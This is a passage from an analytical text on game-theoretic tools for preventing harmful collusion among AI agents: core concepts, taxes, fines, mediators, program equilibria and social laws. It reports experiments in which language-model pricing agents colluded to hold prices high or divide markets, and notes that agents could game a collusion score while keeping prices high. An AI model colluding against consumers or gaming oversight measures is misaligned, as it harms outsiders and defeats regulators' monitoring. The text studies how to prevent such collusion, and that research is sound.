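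An outcome can also stay in the core because of a threat that nobody would carry out. In another of their games, player 1's goal is met and player 2's is not. Player 2 could succeed by changing its action, unless player 1 responded with an action that left both goals unmet. Player 1 would gain nothing from that response, but its possibility keeps the outcome in the core. Gutierrez and colleagues therefore define a *strong core*, in which a response counts only if every agent whose goal was originally met still succeeds. The strong core is never empty for two or three players, but they found by a computer search of small games that it can be empty for four.

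Neither version counts harm to players who cannot resist it. Suppose player 1 alone decides whether the system goes up or down and is satisfied either way, while player 2 wants up and player 3 wants down. Both choices are in the core, because the player who loses cannot change the outcome. This game has no strong secure equilibrium, because player 1 can always switch its choice and harm whichever of the other two is satisfied, while staying satisfied itself.

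In the one-shot duopoly, the core consists of every division of 6 units between the firms, which is the monopoly output. At any other total, both firms could gain by moving to 6 units and dividing the profit suitably. At 6 units, no firm can guarantee itself more, because its rival could flood the market. For the equal cartel, the threat doesn't even have to be that drastic. If the rival simply responds with its own most profitable output, a firm that deviates can earn at most 18, which it already has. The tests select the following outcomes when the agents meet once:

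| Test | Shared cluster | Duopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Nash equilibrium | None | None |
| Coalition-proof Nash equilibrium | Both overrun their quotas | Competition |
| Strong secure equilibrium | Both overrun their quotas | No output |
| Core | Both keep to their quotas | Monopoly output |

Rational verification can detect what binding agreements lead to in both games. In the cluster game, the property "no agent overruns its quota" holds throughout the core. In the duopoly, "the price never rises above 4" fails everywhere in the core, because the price there is always 6.

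Such checks can require a lot of computation. For two or more agents with temporal-logic goals, both questions about the core are 2EXPTIME-complete, which puts them among the hardest problems solvable in doubly exponential time. For example, a running time of 2 to the power 2ⁿ reaches about four billion steps at n = 5. Gutierrez and colleagues still suggest MCMAS, an existing verification tool, as a practical way to run checks on the core.

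An operator who learns that every stable outcome breaks the price limit knows not to rely on the firms' own agreements to keep prices within it. The firms still earn 18 each from the cartel, so the outcome will change only if somebody changes the game. One way to do this is equilibrium design, which adjusts payoffs until the unwanted equilibria disappear.

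## Fixed objectives and what taxes, subsidies and sanctions add

Changing the definition of stability doesn't change the profits that make the cartel worthwhile. This suggests that, more generally, coalition tests can't remove the incentive to collude when nobody can change the agents' payoffs.

### The selection argument

The argument has three premises:

1. The players, their actions and their payoffs determine which profiles are Nash equilibria.
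2. A refinement, such as strong or coalition-proof Nash equilibrium, keeps some of these equilibria and discards the rest. It never adds one.
3. In some games every Nash equilibrium is harmful, and in others the agents all prefer a harmful equilibrium to the harmless ones.

Therefore, no refinement prevents harm in those games. If every equilibrium is harmful, a refinement either keeps a harmful one or eliminates them all. If the agents prefer a harmful equilibrium, a theorist could define a refinement that keeps only a harmless one, but the agents would gain by switching together to the one they prefer.

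Actions and payoffs alone don't quite determine the equilibria. The two firms face the same possible outputs and profits in each round whether they meet once or repeatedly, but the cartel is an equilibrium only if they meet repeatedly. In three-player matching pennies, a secret shared coin made a stable agreement possible where none had existed. The description of the game therefore has to include how often the agents meet, what they observe and which signals they share. The premise is then true by definition, but only for players who act on their payoffs. The four Gemini sellers that stayed at a price of 3.00, for example, were not in equilibrium.

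The claim that refinements never add an outcome holds for the strong, coalition-proof and semi-strong tests. The core contains mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but this is not a counterexample, because the core relies on binding agreements or timely responses, and giving the agents the means for either changes the game.

The last premise is true of the prisoner's dilemma, the service game and the repeated duopoly, but not of every game with a bad equilibrium. *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (2026) argues that no agent will leave an inefficient Nash equilibrium on its own, so a regulator must design incentives that shift the agents to a better one. This conclusion is too strong when groups can coordinate. In the game about paying to warn a partner, both agents can move to the better equilibrium together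 without external incentives. Incentives are necessary only when the rest of the game is fixed and either the better outcome is not an equilibrium or the agents prefer a harmful one.

### A tax on defection

Suppose the operator of the shared cluster charges an agent a fee t whenever it overruns its quota. The payoffs become:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 − t |
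| **Agent 1 defects** | 5 − t, 0 | 1 − t, 1 − t |

Defecting now gains an agent 2 − t if the other cooperates and 1 − t if the other defects. The agents' behaviour therefore changes only when the fee passes 1 and again when it passes 2:

| Fee | Nash equilibria without randomisation | Strong Nash equilibria | Payoffs after the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both defect | None | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 1.5 | Exactly one defects | Exactly one defects | 3.5 and 0 |
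| 2.5 | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | 3, 3 |

With a fee below 1, defecting is still dominant. The agents behave as before and are poorer by the amount of the fee.

With a fee between 1 and 2, an agent wants to defect against a cooperator but not against another defector. The profile in which one agent exploits the other is now a strong Nash equilibrium, because the defector already has the highest payoff in the table and would refuse any joint move. The game had no strong equilibrium without the fee, so an operator who checked only for one might count this as progress. But the agent that cooperates gets 0, less than the 1 it got without the fee. The outcome doesn't count as harm to members, since no other outcome is better for both, but it isn't what the operator wanted.

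If the fee is above 2, cooperating is dominant and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. This equilibrium is also strong, because no outcome gives either agent more than 3. Neither agent pays the fee in this equilibrium, so the threat of it is enough. If the fee is exactly 1 or 2, some agent is indifferent and the equilibria from both sides of that threshold remain.

The operator could instead charge only an agent that overruns alone. With a fee of 2.5, such an agent gets 2.5, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Mutual defection remains one too, because each agent gets 1 and would get 0 by switching alone. The coalition tests are useful in this game because they reject mutual defection and keep mutual cooperation. Once the fee has made mutual cooperation an equilibrium, the agents can settle on it because they both prefer it. But as in the warning game, they have to trust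 each other, and an agent should cooperate only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will.

A reward for keeping to the quota has the same thresholds as the fee on every overrun, but it is expensive. The operator would have to pay each agent more than 2 per round, or over 4 in total, to raise the agents' earnings from the cluster, excluding the reward, from 2 to 6.

The thresholds also assume that the operator detects every overrun. If it detects only half of them, the fee has to exceed 4. If it also wrongly charges cooperating agents 10% of the time, the fee has to exceed 5, because the difference in expected fees between defecting and cooperating has to be more than 2. Each cooperating agent then loses, on average, a little over 0.5 a round to mistaken charges.

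### Designing equilibria on a budget

The cluster has four outcomes, so an operator can work out the right fee by hand. *Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2019) poses the same problem for larger systems. It uses the kind of games that rational verification checks, in which the system moves from state to state as the agents act. Each agent receives a payoff in every state and wants the highest long-run average. An outsider, called the *principal*, wants the system to have some property and has a budget for rewarding any agent in any state.

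In the weak version of the problem, the principal looks for rewards that make the property hold in at least one Nash equilibrium. In the strong version, the rewards must ensure that at least one Nash equilibrium exists and that the property holds in every equilibrium.

The weak version guarantees little, as the repeated duopoly shows. Competition in every round is a Nash equilibrium, so the property "the price never rises above 4" already holds in at least one equilibrium and the principal doesn't need to spend anything, but the firms still prefer the cartel. A solution to the strong version guarantees much more, because a property that holds in all Nash equilibria also holds in any that pass the coalition tests.

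*Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the strong version with two delivery robots on a three-by-two grid. Each robot travels back and forth between opposite corners. Each move subtracts 1 from a robot's payoff, and reaching the next corner adds 3. The shortest trip takes two moves, through either of the two middle squares, for an average payoff of 1/2 per move. The robots risk colliding if both keep crossing the same middle square at the same time, but this is a Nash equilibrium because neither gains by changing its route.

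The principal can offer each robot an extra reward of 1 for every trip through a middle square, with a different square for each robot. A robot then averages 1 per move on its rewarded route and less on any other, so in every Nash equilibrium the robots end up using different middle squares.

A long-run average ignores any finite number of early rounds, so the robots may collide many times before they settle and still be in equilibrium. The budget also understates the cost. It counts each promised reward once, for a total of four units here, but the robots collect the rewards on every trip, so the principal pays them a combined one unit per move for as long as the system runs.

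The algorithm for finding suitable rewards relies on the agents' ability to punish anyone who deviates. A path through the game can occur in a Nash equilibrium if every agent gets at least as much by following it as it could secure by deviating and having all the others turn against it. In an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects can secure an average of only 1 if the other then defects forever. Mutual cooperation, which gives each agent 3, is therefore an equilibrium path, but so is mutual defection, which gives each exactly 1. The algorithm guesses a set of rewards, calculates what each agent could secure under them, and searches for a path that has the desired property and gives every agent at least that much.

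Gutierrez and colleagues prove that both versions are PSPACE-complete for properties written in their full temporal language, the same class as ordinary model checking. For a simpler language, which can express properties such as "if requests keep arriving, replies keep arriving", the weak version is NP-complete and the strong version is one level harder. The number of possible reward schemes still grows quickly. There are about 30 million with two agents, ten states and a budget of ten units.

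These results assume that the principal knows the whole game, including every agent's payoffs. *A Systematic Approach to Mechanism Design with Stochastic Dynamic Stability* (2026) notes that mechanism design usually assumes instead that the manager doesn't know how the agents value outcomes. On the cluster, an operator who thought an agent gained 1.4 by defecting against a cooperator, when it actually gained 2, might set a fee of 1.5 and end up with one agent exploiting the other.

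### Goals that no tax can shift

A fee of just over 2 works because the agents weigh it against their other payoffs, which some agents may not do. *Endogenous games with goals* (Turrini, 2013) describes artificial agents as typically pursuing an assigned task first and saving time or power second. An agent that always puts its task first will pay any fee to overrun its quota if that is the only way to finish a job due today.

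Wooldridge, Endriss and colleagues (2013) studied taxes on agents of this kind in *Incentive engineering for Boolean games*. Each player in a Boolean game controls some true-or-false variables and wants a particular logical formula to be true. It considers costs only when choosing between outcomes that are equally good for that goal. A tax can steer such players towards a desirable equilibrium or rule out some undesirable ones, but it can only influence how a player reaches its goal, or what it does when the goal is out of reach.

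*Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games* (Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge, 2023) extends this model to games that continue forever. It shows that every equilibrium under a tax is also an equilibrium of the cost-free game, where agents care only about their goals. If a strategy profile is not an equilibrium of the cost-free game, some agent is missing its goal and could achieve it by deviating, and no tax will stop it from doing so.

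The selection argument therefore also applies to taxes when agents always put their goals first. Taxes can remove equilibria from the cost-free game but cannot add any. If all of that game's equilibria are harmful, no tax can prevent the harm. For agents with numerical payoffs, however, a tax can create a new equilibrium, as the fee on the cluster does.

Within this limit, taxes that depend on history can achieve more than fixed ones. A *static* tax charges the same amount whenever an agent takes a given action in a given state. A *dynamic* tax can also depend on what happened earlier. Suppose two agents can both finish their jobs by taking turns on a fast machine, but the system's state does not record who used it last. A static tax must charge an agent the same for a second turn in a row as for the first, while a dynamic tax can charge more for the second. Hyland and colleagues prove that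 for some games and properties, some dynamic tax leaves only good equilibria but no static tax does.

They also work out when a tax can remove a given finite set of equilibria. For each unwanted profile, there must be some agent that a tax could induce to change its choice without losing a goal it has already achieved. These changes may form a cycle, but only if at least two agents take part. A single agent can't complete a cycle, because its costs would have to fall at every step and still return to where they began. Two agents can, as in matching pennies, where one wants the choices to match and the other wants them to differ.

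Hyland and colleagues illustrate the use of such taxes with two robots whose only goal is never to crash. The robots can achieve this in many ways, including by standing still. A principal who wants them to pick apples and carry them to a basket can tax everything else. The tax works because the robots can avoid it without risking a crash.

### Fining a cartel

Profit-seeking firms are easier to influence, since money is their objective. Suppose an authority fines each firm in the duopoly more than 2 in any round in which the price exceeds 4. If the firms earn the monopoly profit of 36, they keep less than 32 in total after the fines, and they would earn 32 by competing. Competition becomes a strong Nash equilibrium, whether the firms meet once or repeatedly, because no outcome gives them more than 32 in total. No outcome with a price above 4 is still a strong equilibrium, since both firms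 would gain by producing 8 units in total and dividing the profit suitably.

The fine makes the consumers' loss count in the firms' payoffs, where the test can detect it. But the authority has to decide that 4 is the right amount, and it has to catch the firms.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition pS ≥ Δπ for such deterrence. p is the probability that the authority detects and punishes collusion within its monitoring period, S is the loss from that punishment, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding for one round. In the duopoly, Δπ is 2. A cartel member earns 18, so a fine of 35% of its profit would be 6.3, and the firm would have to expect at least a 32% chance of being fined. The condition is sufficient only if the monitoring period is a single round. If detection takes five rounds, the firm will have earned an extra 10, so pS has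 to be at least 10.

### Sanctions and prohibitions in a simulated market

In January 2026 Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested this approach on language-model agents. They used the two-firm, two-product market in which earlier agents had divided the products between themselves. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash were matched in six pairings, three of a model with itself and three of different models. Each pairing played 15 runs under each of three conditions, for 90 runs per condition.

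In one condition the agents had no rules. In another, their prompts prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting supply, and warned that their decisions might be monitored. In the third, a program checked for signs of collusion and imposed sanctions from a public list called a *governance graph*. This graph lists each status a firm can have, such as "warned" or "fined", and what moves a firm from one to another. Fines rose from 35% to 75% and then 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Persistent offenders faced temporary suspension, and firms that changed their behaviour could earn relief.

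The researchers scored each run from 0, for no evidence of collusion, to 4, for severe collusion:

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Sanctions lowered the average score in all six pairings. The prohibition did not reliably do so. Under it, the average fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms used Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both used GPT-5 Mini. This is roughly what we would expect from the selection argument, since a ban without a penalty does not change any payoffs.

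The threat of sanctions was rarely enough on its own. At least one firm received a sanction in 81 of the 90 runs, and the program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. These agents seem to have changed their behavior after punishment, or because of what they read alongside it, whereas ideal players would have read the list and avoided the fines.

The experiment cannot separate those explanations, because firms under sanctions also received a notice every round with their own status, their rival's status and advice to "diversify across commodities". This advice is close to telling them how to score well. A condition with the same notices but no fines would have shown how much the fines mattered.

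The choice of measure is a more serious problem. The score depends on how far each firm specialises in one product and how unequal the firms' shares of each product are, compared with the competitive equilibrium. The program used the same two signs, among others, to decide whom to punish. Firms could therefore improve their score by spreading their output across both products, even if they kept prices high. In the duopoly with one product, the equal cartel and competition both give each firm half the market, so a measure based on shares would show no collusion. The fall in profits suggests that the sanctions did more than rearrange production, but the fines account for part of that fall.

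Suspension could hurt consumers while it lasts. If an authority suspends one firm in the duopoly, the other maximizes its profit by producing 6 units at a price of 6, which leaves consumers no better off than under the cartel.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also used trial runs to find settings for their system that reduced severe collusion. The 90 reported runs were new, so this doesn't invalidate the result, but a regulator in an unfamiliar market could not expect to do as well on the first attempt. The experiment also had no more than two firms, and its agents could not talk to each other.

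### A penalty the agents do not know about

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, September 2026) repeated the pricing experiment of Fish and colleagues with DeepSeek-V3.1 and tried three interventions, testing a financial penalty separately from a warning. The first was a warning in the prompt that a regulator was watching and might impose penalties. The second was a deduction from profits that grew with how long and how far prices had stayed above the competitive level. The agents saw their reduced profits but were not told about the penalty. The third was an additional seller that set random prices close to the old competitive price.

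Garra used both of the original instructions, one stressing profitability and the other mentioning that lower prices sell more. On the index below, 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price:

| Intervention | Instruction stressing profitability | Instruction mentioning lower prices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Hidden penalty | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Random seller | −0.37 | −0.57 |

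Under the first instruction, prices were above the competitive level in all seven runs without an intervention, in six with the warning and in three with the hidden penalty. Garra searched the agents' written plans and found no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. The penalty therefore seems to work because the agents learn from experience that high prices are less profitable, not because they expect punishment. The figures for the random seller use separate benchmarks, because a third seller lowers both the competitive and the monopoly price.

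The warning appeared to have a larger effect here than the written prohibition had in the other experiment. Different models and markets may explain this, or it may be chance. Garra ran each combination only seven times, and the significance tests compare the two instructions under each intervention, not the interventions with each other, so the order of the interventions is plausible but not established.

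Leaving aside the random seller, the largest difference between two figures in the table comes from changing the agent's instruction, even though both versions tell it to maximise long-run profit. Without any intervention, replacing the first instruction with the second lowers the index by 0.74, compared with 0.49 for the hidden penalty and 0.33 for the warning. Whoever writes an agent's prompt may therefore have more influence over its prices than a regulator who can affect only its profits.

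### Agents that care about outsiders

Now drop the assumption of fixed objectives. Suppose each firm in the duopoly maximises its profit plus λ times consumer surplus, where λ is the weight it gives to consumers. With total output Q, up to 12 units, the firms' objectives add up to

Q(12 − Q) + 2λ · Q²/2 = 12Q − (1 − λ)Q².

This is highest at Q = 6/(1 − λ). With no weight on consumers, the joint optimum is the monopoly output of 6. A weight of 0.25 raises it to 8, the output of ordinary competition, and a weight of 0.5 raises it to 12, where the price equals the cost of production and no further output could benefit anyone. A weight of 0.5 is enough for efficiency because both firms apply it.

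The weights also change what the firms do when they compete:

| Weight on consumers | Output if they collude | Output if they compete | Consumer surplus if they collude | Consumer surplus if they compete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8 | 18 | 32 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 9.6 | 32 | 46.1 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 12 | 72 | 72 |

At 0.25, collusion still harms consumers, but it leaves them no worse off than competition between firms that care only about profit. At 0.5, the firms gain nothing by colluding. If each produces 6 units, neither can do better by changing its output alone, and they cannot both do better by changing output together, so the efficient outcome is a strong Nash equilibrium even when they meet only once. The coalition test now selects the best outcome for consumers because the firms' objectives include consumer welfare.

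A subsidy could give profit-seeking firms the same incentives. At a weight of 0.25, a government would have to pay each firm a quarter of consumer surplus, which is 8 per firm each round if the firms produce 8 units in total. Changing the objective creates these incentives without the payment, provided the agent can estimate consumer surplus and its designers have thought of everyone who might lose.

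Small improvements in objectives don't always help. Suppose each agent on the shared cluster gives weight w to the other's payoff. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting 1 + w, so an agent cooperates only if w is above 1/4. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting 5, so w has to be above 2/3. Between these values, one agent exploits the other, as with a fee between 1 and 2. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's service game, even agents that care almost entirely about quality choose the lowest level.

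Companies that build agents separately can each choose only their own agent's objective. In the duopoly, each firm still has a reason to make its agent care about consumers, as long as the firms compete and each knows the other's objective. If only one firm gives consumers a weight of 0.25, it produces more and its rival produces less. The first firm's profit rises from 16 to about 17.9, while the rival's falls to about 10.7. If the rival then adopts the same weight, both firms earn 11.5 and consumer surplus is 46.1. A weight of 0.25 is therefore more profitable than zero whichever of the two the other firm chooses, and the companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would earn more if they agreed to build agents that ignore consumers, so they could also collude in choosing objectives.

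## Prevention that leaves payoffs unchanged

Someone who can't change the agents' objectives or payoffs can still change what the agents can promise, what they can do and what they know about one another. Reliable promises would end the harm on the shared cluster, where each agent gets 1 because neither can trust the other to keep to its quota. But they would also let the firms in the duopoly sustain a cartel even when they meet only once.

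### Contracts that destroy payoff

*Preplay Losing Contracts* (Fligler, 2026) studies players who sign an agreement before playing a prisoner's dilemma. Under a *losing contract*, a player who defects gives up part of its own payoff, and nobody else receives it.

On the cluster, the forfeit has to exceed 2, like the operator's fee on every overrun. Fligler's convention is to take the largest gain from defecting and add one unit, which gives a forfeit of 3:

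| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 2, 0 | −2, −2 |

As with the fee, mutual cooperation is now the only Nash equilibrium and is also a strong equilibrium, and neither agent ever pays. If the contract takes effect only when both agents sign, neither gains by refusing, because they would then play the original game and get 1 each.

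Fligler extends this to any number of players, as long as fixing some players' actions still leaves the others in a prisoner's dilemma. If each forfeit is larger than the most a player could gain by defecting, everyone cooperating is the only strong Nash equilibrium. It remains strong even if coalition members can share their gains.

The condition on the game is necessary. In one of Fligler's examples, three players get 8 each if all cooperate. If one defects, that player gets 3 and the others get 10 each. If two defect, they get 11 each and the third gets 1. If all three defect, they get 2 each. This is not a prisoner's dilemma, because a player who defects alone does worse than by cooperating. A forfeit of 2 for defecting makes cooperation dominant, but two players who defect together still get 9 each after the forfeit, so cooperation is not a strong equilibrium. It is still coalition-proof,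 because either of the two could get 10 by going back to cooperating.

It also matters that nobody receives the forfeit. Suppose three players get 7, 7 and 11 when all cooperate, and 16, 5 and 3 when only player 1 defects. A forfeit of 10 would deter player 1 by leaving it with 6. But if the 10 goes to player 2, player 2 ends up with 15 and can secretly promise to return 2 of it. Player 1 then gets 8 and player 2 gets 13, so both gain from the defection. Fligler shows that splitting the payment equally between the other two players does not solve the problem.

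A losing contract is not an external incentive, because the agents choose the penalty themselves. It does change the payoffs in the table, though it leaves the agents' objectives fixed.

It also needs an external agent. Fligler notes that this agent must be able to collect what players give up, or at least make sure it is destroyed rather than kept by another player. On the cluster, each agent could deposit computing credits with the operator, who would delete the credits of any agent that overran. As with a fee, the operator would have to detect overruns reliably. An agent with nothing to deposit could not make a credible promise.

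Instead of using forfeits, agents can give up actions, which leaves payoffs unchanged. The order matters, because if agent 1 gives up defecting first, agent 2 can defect and get 5, leaving agent 1 with nothing. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe how players can take turns disarming in small steps, verifying each step before the next. Deciding whether such a process can reach a good outcome is NP-hard in general, but cooperation can always be reached if players can also give up particular ways of randomising. Conitzer and Oesterheld consider this more natural for AI agents than for people, because AI agents can commit to code that rules these out.

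### Programs that condition on other programs

Software can make a promise conditional without a deposit. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes games in which each player submits a program that reads the other players' programs before choosing an action. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

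If both agents on the cluster submit this program, both cooperate and get 3. If only one does, the other faces a defector and gets at most 1. The payoffs of the four outcomes stay the same, but each agent's strategy can now depend on the other's, even though they act only once.

Tennenholtz proves only that no single player gains by changing its program. With two agents, stability against coalitions also follows, because the agents cannot both get more than 3. The game between programs therefore has a strong Nash equilibrium, although the original game has none. Two programs that always defect still form a Nash equilibrium, but it is neither strong nor coalition-proof, because both agents would gain by switching together to the program that compares texts.

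Tennenholtz shows that, in any game, similar programs can produce any payoffs that the players could reach by randomising separately, as long as each player gets at least the amount the others could hold it down to. If one player's program differs, the other players' programs switch to the actions that hold that player down. The programs check the players in a fixed order and punish the first one that differs, so the proof does not cover two players who deviate together.

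Comparing texts is also fragile, because two companies that added different comments to the same program would defect against each other. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a more robust program, which cooperates 1% of the time and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. Two such programs always cooperate, because one of the nested simulations eventually hits the 1% case and every program above it copies that choice. This takes about 100 runs on average. On the cluster, an agent that always defected against this program would get 5 in 1% of cases and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.04.

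In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider programs of this kind relatively robust because they respond in the same way to any two programs that behave the same. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* warns that conditional promises that refer to each other may still lead to circular reasoning or fail to determine a single outcome. For example, if two agents each promise to cooperate if the other does, they keep their promises whether they both cooperate or both defect.

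All of this assumes that the program an agent shows is the one it will run. A company that hosts its agent on its own servers could publish one program and run another, so somebody has to verify that they match.

### Mediators that act for the agents

A mediator can make cooperation conditional even if the agents cannot read each other's code. *Strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) studies a mediator that chooses actions for the agents that delegate to it, rather than only recommending actions. The mediator cannot change payoffs or force agents to delegate, but it reliably follows a rule that the agents know in advance.

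On the cluster, the rule could be to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect for an agent that delegates alone:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects | Agent 2 delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Agent 1 delegates** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other agent delegates too. Delegation by both is a strong Nash equilibrium, because an agent that deviates alone gets at most 1 and the two together cannot both get more than 3. Mutual defection is still a Nash equilibrium, but it is no longer coalition-proof, because the agents can credibly agree to delegate. The mediator therefore changes the coalition-proof outcome from the worst for the pair to the best.

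With more agents, the mediator must be able to respond to any group that leaves by choosing actions for the remaining agents so that those who left cannot all gain. In the three-pirate example, two pirates who defect together get 150 coins each if the third cooperates, but if all three defect, each gets 100. A mediator can therefore cooperate for everyone who delegates, but defect for the remaining pirate if the other two leave. Those two then cannot both get more than 100, because they never receive more than 200 between them when the third defects. Delegation by all three is a strong equilibrium, and it doesn't require adding a "betray" action with new payoffs.

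No such response exists when three players divide five coins by majority vote, because the two players with the fewest coins can always guarantee themselves more, whatever the mediator does on behalf of the third. Programs that condition on one another fail in the same way. In general, neither mediators nor such programs can make an outcome outside the core a strong equilibrium, because some coalition could guarantee its members a better result without anyone else's cooperation.

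Monderer and Tennenholtz show that mediators can make good outcomes stable against coalitions in a wide range of settings. How much a mediator can do depends partly on the information it has. In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz compare mediators with different information and find a natural class of mediators that can sustain fair and efficient outcomes, even against deviations in which some coalition members only break even.

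### Why a cartel can use the same devices

Suppose the two firms in the duopoly can each produce only 3 or 4 units. Their profits are then:

| | Firm 2 produces 3 | Firm 2 produces 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 produces 3** | 18, 18 | 15, 20 |
| **Firm 1 produces 4** | 20, 15 | 16, 16 |

This is the cluster game with 15 added to every payoff, which doesn't change what any agent or coalition would gain by deviating. So a contract, program or mediator that makes the agents keep to their quotas also makes the firms keep to the cartel.

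The devices still work when the firms can choose any output. A contract under which a firm forfeits more than 2.25 if it produces anything but 3 units removes the gain from cheating. If both firms use programs that produce 3 units when their texts match and 4 otherwise, a firm that cheats earns at most 16. The same limit applies if a mediator produces 3 units for each firm when both delegate, and 4 for a firm that delegates alone. In each case, the cartel is a strong Nash equilibrium even if the firms meet only once, and consumers again lose 14.

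An operator who wants to help the agents on the cluster without helping a cartel has to consider the effects on outsiders, which appear in neither payoff table. A mediator could refuse to carry out any plan that raises the price above 4, and whoever holds the deposits could refuse to enforce a contract that restricts supply. Relying on such third parties is a weakness when agents want to cooperate for good reasons, but it lets someone block a harmful agreement. Programs that read one another don't provide this safeguard if the firms can exchange and verify code without a third party.

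### Why binding agreements can still be inefficient

Even if agents can make any agreement binding at no cost, some may not want to join. Ray and Vohra (1997), in *Equilibrium Binding Agreements*, question the common view among economists that fully informed parties who can make binding agreements will exploit every gain from cooperation.

In their model, negotiations start with everyone in one group, and any subgroup may leave for good. Members of a group can make binding agreements with one another but not with anyone outside. A subgroup considering leaving predicts what the others will do in their own interest, including whether they will split up further. In strong Nash equilibrium, it would instead assume that the others will keep their strategies, and in the core, that they will do it as much harm as they can.

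For two players, this usually gives an efficient result. The only binding agreement in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual cooperation. In the duopoly, the firms agree on the monopoly output, and neither accepts a profit below 16, because it can get that much by leaving the agreement. The core would also allow divisions that give one firm almost nothing.

Three players can fail to agree. Ray and Vohra's main application is a public good, such as a security service that several agents share. Here is a version with convenient numbers. A service of y units costs y in total and is worth 2√y to each of three agents, whether or not they pay for it. Each group buys the amount that is best for its members, and they split the cost:

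| Who pays | Units bought | Payoff of each agent that pays | Payoff of each agent that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 9 | 3 | – |
| Two agents | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| One agent | 1 | 1 | 2 |

An agent that leaves the full agreement gets 4 instead of 3, provided that the other two continue to contribute. They do, because each already gets 2 and would get at most 2 by leaving too. Unequal shares don't help, because the three can get at most 9 in total, so under any agreement at least one agent gets 3 or less and would prefer to leave.

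The result is one free rider with 4 and two payers with 2 each. All three are worse off than if they bought 9 units and divided the cost so that the free rider got 4⅓ and the others 2⅓ each. Ray and Vohra's model doesn't let groups merge again after a split, and they acknowledge that this is a serious limitation. But they add that a new agreement would not settle the matter, since another agent might then object. In this example, either of the agents with 2⅓ could leave and hope to get 4.

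The same problem can protect consumers. Ray and Vohra apply their model to firms that choose how much to produce. They find that, among markets with up to nine firms, those with five to eight cannot sustain a monopoly that includes every firm.

Applying the duopoly's demand curve to three firms shows why the number of firms matters. As a cartel, the three would share the monopoly profit and earn 12 each. If one left and the other two stayed together, the firm that left would earn 16. But the other two would earn only 8 each and could get 9 each by separating, so all three would end up with 9. Since that is less than the 12 they earn together, no firm leaves and the cartel survives.

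In a cartel of all five firms, each earns 7.2. If one leaves, the other four do best by splitting into two pairs, each acting as a single firm. The firm that left then earns 9, and the paired firms earn 4.5 each, more than the 4 they would get if all four stayed together or all five competed separately. So one firm leaves, and the price falls from 6 to 3. But this protection isn't reliable, because with nine firms Ray and Vohra again find an agreement that is efficient for the firms.

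### Restrictions on actions

Restrictions on agents' actions can protect people whose losses don't affect the agents, but commitments by the agents cannot. In 1995 Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied such restrictions, called *social laws*, for groups of artificial agents. Like traffic rules, a social law is fixed in advance and limits what every agent may do, so the agents don't have to negotiate each time they meet.

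On the cluster, a scheduler that blocks overruns leaves each agent with one action, and both get 3. In the duopoly, a rule could require each firm to produce at least 4 units. Total output would then be at least 8, so the price could not exceed 4, however patient the firms are and whatever they agree. Competition is a strong Nash equilibrium under this rule, because joint profit cannot exceed 32 at the outputs the rule allows. The rule protects consumers without a fine by making the harmful agreement impossible.

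Whoever writes the rule has to know which actions cause harm. The minimum of 4 units suits a product that costs nothing to make. If each unit cost 6 to make, competing firms would produce 2 units each and sell them at a price of 8. The same minimum would force them to sell 8 units in total at a price of 4, so each firm would lose 8 a round. A minimum set too low would still allow a cartel.

A rule also covers only the actions its author thought of. Agents that cannot exceed their processor quotas may still overload the cluster's network. The scheduler can enforce the quotas because every job passes through it. A regulator who cannot physically stop a firm from cutting output has to penalize the firm for breaking the rule, and that penalty is an external incentive.

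Restrictions can also remove a threat that sustains a good agreement. In the fair-exchange protocol, Charlie refrains from helping Alice cheat Bob because Bob would then stop trading with her. A rule requiring every agent to keep trading would remove Bob's protection.

### Limits on what agents observe

A regulator who doesn't know the right output can try to make a cartel harder to maintain. Idowu and colleagues collect such measures from human markets. In an open auction with rising bids, cartel members can signal to each other and respond immediately when one of them cheats. Competition authorities therefore often recommend sealed bids, which let a member undercut the others and win before they find out. When the European Commission found that container shipping companies were publicly announcing future price rises, it made them stop publishing non-binding price intentions but didn't fine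 them.

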